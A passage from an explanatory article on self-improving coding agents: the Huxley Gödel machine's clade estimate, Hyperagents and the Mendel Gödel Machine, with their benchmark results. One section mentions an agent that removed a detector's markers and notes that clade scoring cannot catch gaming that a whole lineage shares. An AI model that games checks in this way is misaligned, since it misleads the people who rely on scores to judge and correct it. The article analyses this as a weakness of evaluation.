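Nobody can observe the end of a search in advance, so the Huxley machine uses an estimate:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in a's clade / tests attempted in a's clade

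Suppose one agent has passed 30 of 50 tests and its descendants have passed 22 of 50. Another agent has passed 20 of 50, and its descendants have passed 37 of 50. Pooling each agent's results with its descendants' gives estimates of 52% and 57%, so the second agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent, despite its own lower score.

The estimate is an average over all the tests taken by a clade, whereas CMP concerns the clade's best agent. If one agent passes nine of its ten tests and nine others pass two of ten each, the estimate is 27%. A clade in which every agent passes four of ten gets a higher estimate, 40%, even though its best agent is weaker. The Huxley machine reduces this problem by giving promising agents more tests. If the outstanding agent takes 50 more and passes 45, the estimate for its clade rises to 48%.

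It chooses parents by *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random value for each clade's success rate from the range its results allow and picks the clade with the highest value. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest value and has another child. The machine also schedules making and testing agents separately, so an agent that fails its first few tests need not go through a full set, whereas in the Darwin machine it could. It makes a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

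### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that someone who knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that:

- only the final agent's performance matters, with no rewards along the way;
- performance means success on the evaluation tasks, and an agent's expected result on a task is the same whenever it takes the test;
- searching for proofs uses none of the budget;
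- each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

In the proof, the Gödel machine also has full knowledge of how performance is measured, and it holds only a parent and a child. It keeps one and permanently discards the other, so everything it can produce later belongs to the clade of the agent it keeps. The expected final result of keeping an agent is therefore that agent's CMP, and the best decision is to keep the agent with the higher CMP.

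This gives a reason to estimate CMP, but it doesn't show that the Huxley machine makes optimal decisions. The machine has only an estimate, which may be poor, and it can return to any agent in its archive.

### Correlations, accuracy and computing time

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared it with the highest success rate that any of an agent's descendants had reached by the end of a run. To avoid using the same evidence twice, they left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant. For the Darwin machine and for SICA, a system that always edits its best agent, the predictor was the agent's own score. The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests:

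| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score is thus a weak guide to its best descendant's score. The clade estimate did better in every column, though only slightly on unweighted SWE-bench results. The best descendant's score is also unreliable, because the highest of many success rates may belong to an agent that got lucky on a few tests. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed their first ten tests before their success rates fell, since easy tasks tend to finish first.

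They also gave each system the same starting agent and 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley machine's best agent solved only two more tasks than the Darwin machine's on each benchmark, a gap that chance could easily produce. The reduction in computing time is much larger, but some of it comes from starting new work as soon as a processor is free, which doesn't depend on the clade estimate.

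A longer run used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the version in which people have checked that every task is solvable. The agent's success rate with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Some of the gain carried over to 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the system had never used, where the improved agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%, a difference of 11 tasks.

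### When every descendant inherits the fault

Many agents in these runs also saved a record of their latest edit inside their own code. The next edit then changed that file, so the new record contained the old one, with plus and minus signs marking changes to changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that such files might help an agent see how one edit affects the next, but even useless files could have spread by hitchhiking.

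Clade estimates can't separate these possibilities, because they credit the whole lineage. They also can't reveal that a benchmark is rewarding the wrong thing, because combining results reduces random error but not an error that every member of the clade shares. Suppose the agent that removed the detector's markers had ten descendants, all without the markers, and all eleven agents took three tests each. All 33 results would be perfect, and the system's estimate for the lineage would be more certain than its estimate for the single agent had been.

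The theorem doesn't help either, because it defines performance as success on the evaluation tasks. If the designer also wants secure or readable code and the tasks don't check for it, an agent with the highest possible CMP may write code that is neither. Tests on other benchmarks can expose a shortcut that works on only one of them, but they won't show that an agent neglects a quality none of them measures.

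### Editing the improvement procedure

A child of the Darwin machine can change its tools and prompts, but a handwritten procedure still determines what it should improve. That procedure suits programming tasks. In other work, skill at the task may not help with rewriting code. For example, an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at editing its own program.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites itself and the task agent. The hyperagent cannot change the tests, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

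On Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the original Darwin machine. The researchers then tried two tasks outside programming. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was writing the reward function that trains a simulated robot. These are median scores on separate test tasks, over five runs:

| Task | Starting agent | Darwin machine | Darwin machine adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
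|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper decisions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the unadapted Darwin machine, but their lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The starting score of zero on papers also exaggerates the gain, because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required form and part of the early progress was learning to do so.

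The most informative experiment separated the two halves of a hyperagent. The researchers took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They chose which hyperagents to transfer by the gains of their descendants, counting later gains for less. They then held the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best new task agent improved on the first:

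| | Original task agent | Transferred task agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0.0 | 0.100 |
| Transferred meta agent | 0.620 | 0.630 |

When both the meta agent and the task agent are transferred, switching back to the original meta agent lowers the score by 0.53, while switching back to the original task agent lowers it by 0.01. These are difference rewards, applied to two large components. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, which is the procedure for making improvements. Zhang and colleagues attribute this benefit to features the meta agents had added to themselves, such as a log of scores across generations and a store of notes. One note recorded that an overcorrection had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%. However, the experiment transferred whole meta agents, so the share due to each feature remains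 unknown.

The advantage may not last. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing over 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred procedure sped up early progress, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the agents' final scores.

### Comparing agents on the same task

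*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence behind each edit, whereas Hyperagents change who designs it. In the Darwin and Huxley machines, each edit responds to one failed attempt, which may reflect a lasting weakness or an accident of that task. The Mendel machine keeps the Huxley machine's method of choosing parents but usually makes one of two other kinds of edit. For the first, it gives the editing model two attempts by the same agent at different tasks and prompts it to identify a weakness that explains both. For the second, it gives the model attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages. If only one agent succeeded, the model edits the failing agent based on what the successful one did differently, without transferring any code between them.

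Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show why comparing failures might help. An agent has 100 features, and each task needs five of them. If one faulty feature causes a task to fail, an editor that picks one of the task's five features at random finds the fault 20% of the time. If the same fault causes two tasks to fail, the tasks have on average only 1 + 16/99 ≈ 1.16 features in common, and a random pick from those finds the fault at least 86% of the time. If the failures have different causes, the features in common may include neither fault.

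With 200 tests per run and a 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the systems produced these results:

| Version | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot, 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Without comparing one agent's tasks | | 79.7% |
| Without comparing lineages | | 74.6% |

Before any evolution, the starting agent solved a larger share of its SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin machine's best agent had in 2025, presumably because it used a better model.

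The Mendel machine leads by three tasks on SWE-bench and by about nine on Polyglot. The Polyglot lead is harder to dismiss, and the machine's best agent also solved 93.3% of the full benchmark. But with only one of the two new kinds of edit, the system did about as well as the Huxley machine, which has neither. Either the two kinds work much better together or the full system had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repetitions.

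The agents evolved on Polyglot were also tested on 60 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent solved 16.7%, the Huxley machine's agent 13.3% and the Mendel machine's agent 26.7%. The Huxley machine's agent solved two fewer tasks than the starting agent it evolved from, a difference that could be luck.

The system is named after Gregor Mendel, who crossed pea plants to work out how they inherit single traits. Using the same task for both agents rules out differences in difficulty, but agents from different lineages still differ in every edit made since their last common ancestor. The editing model has to guess which of these edits explains the result. The system then tests the new agent as a whole, so other inherited code can still hitchhike with a useful edit.
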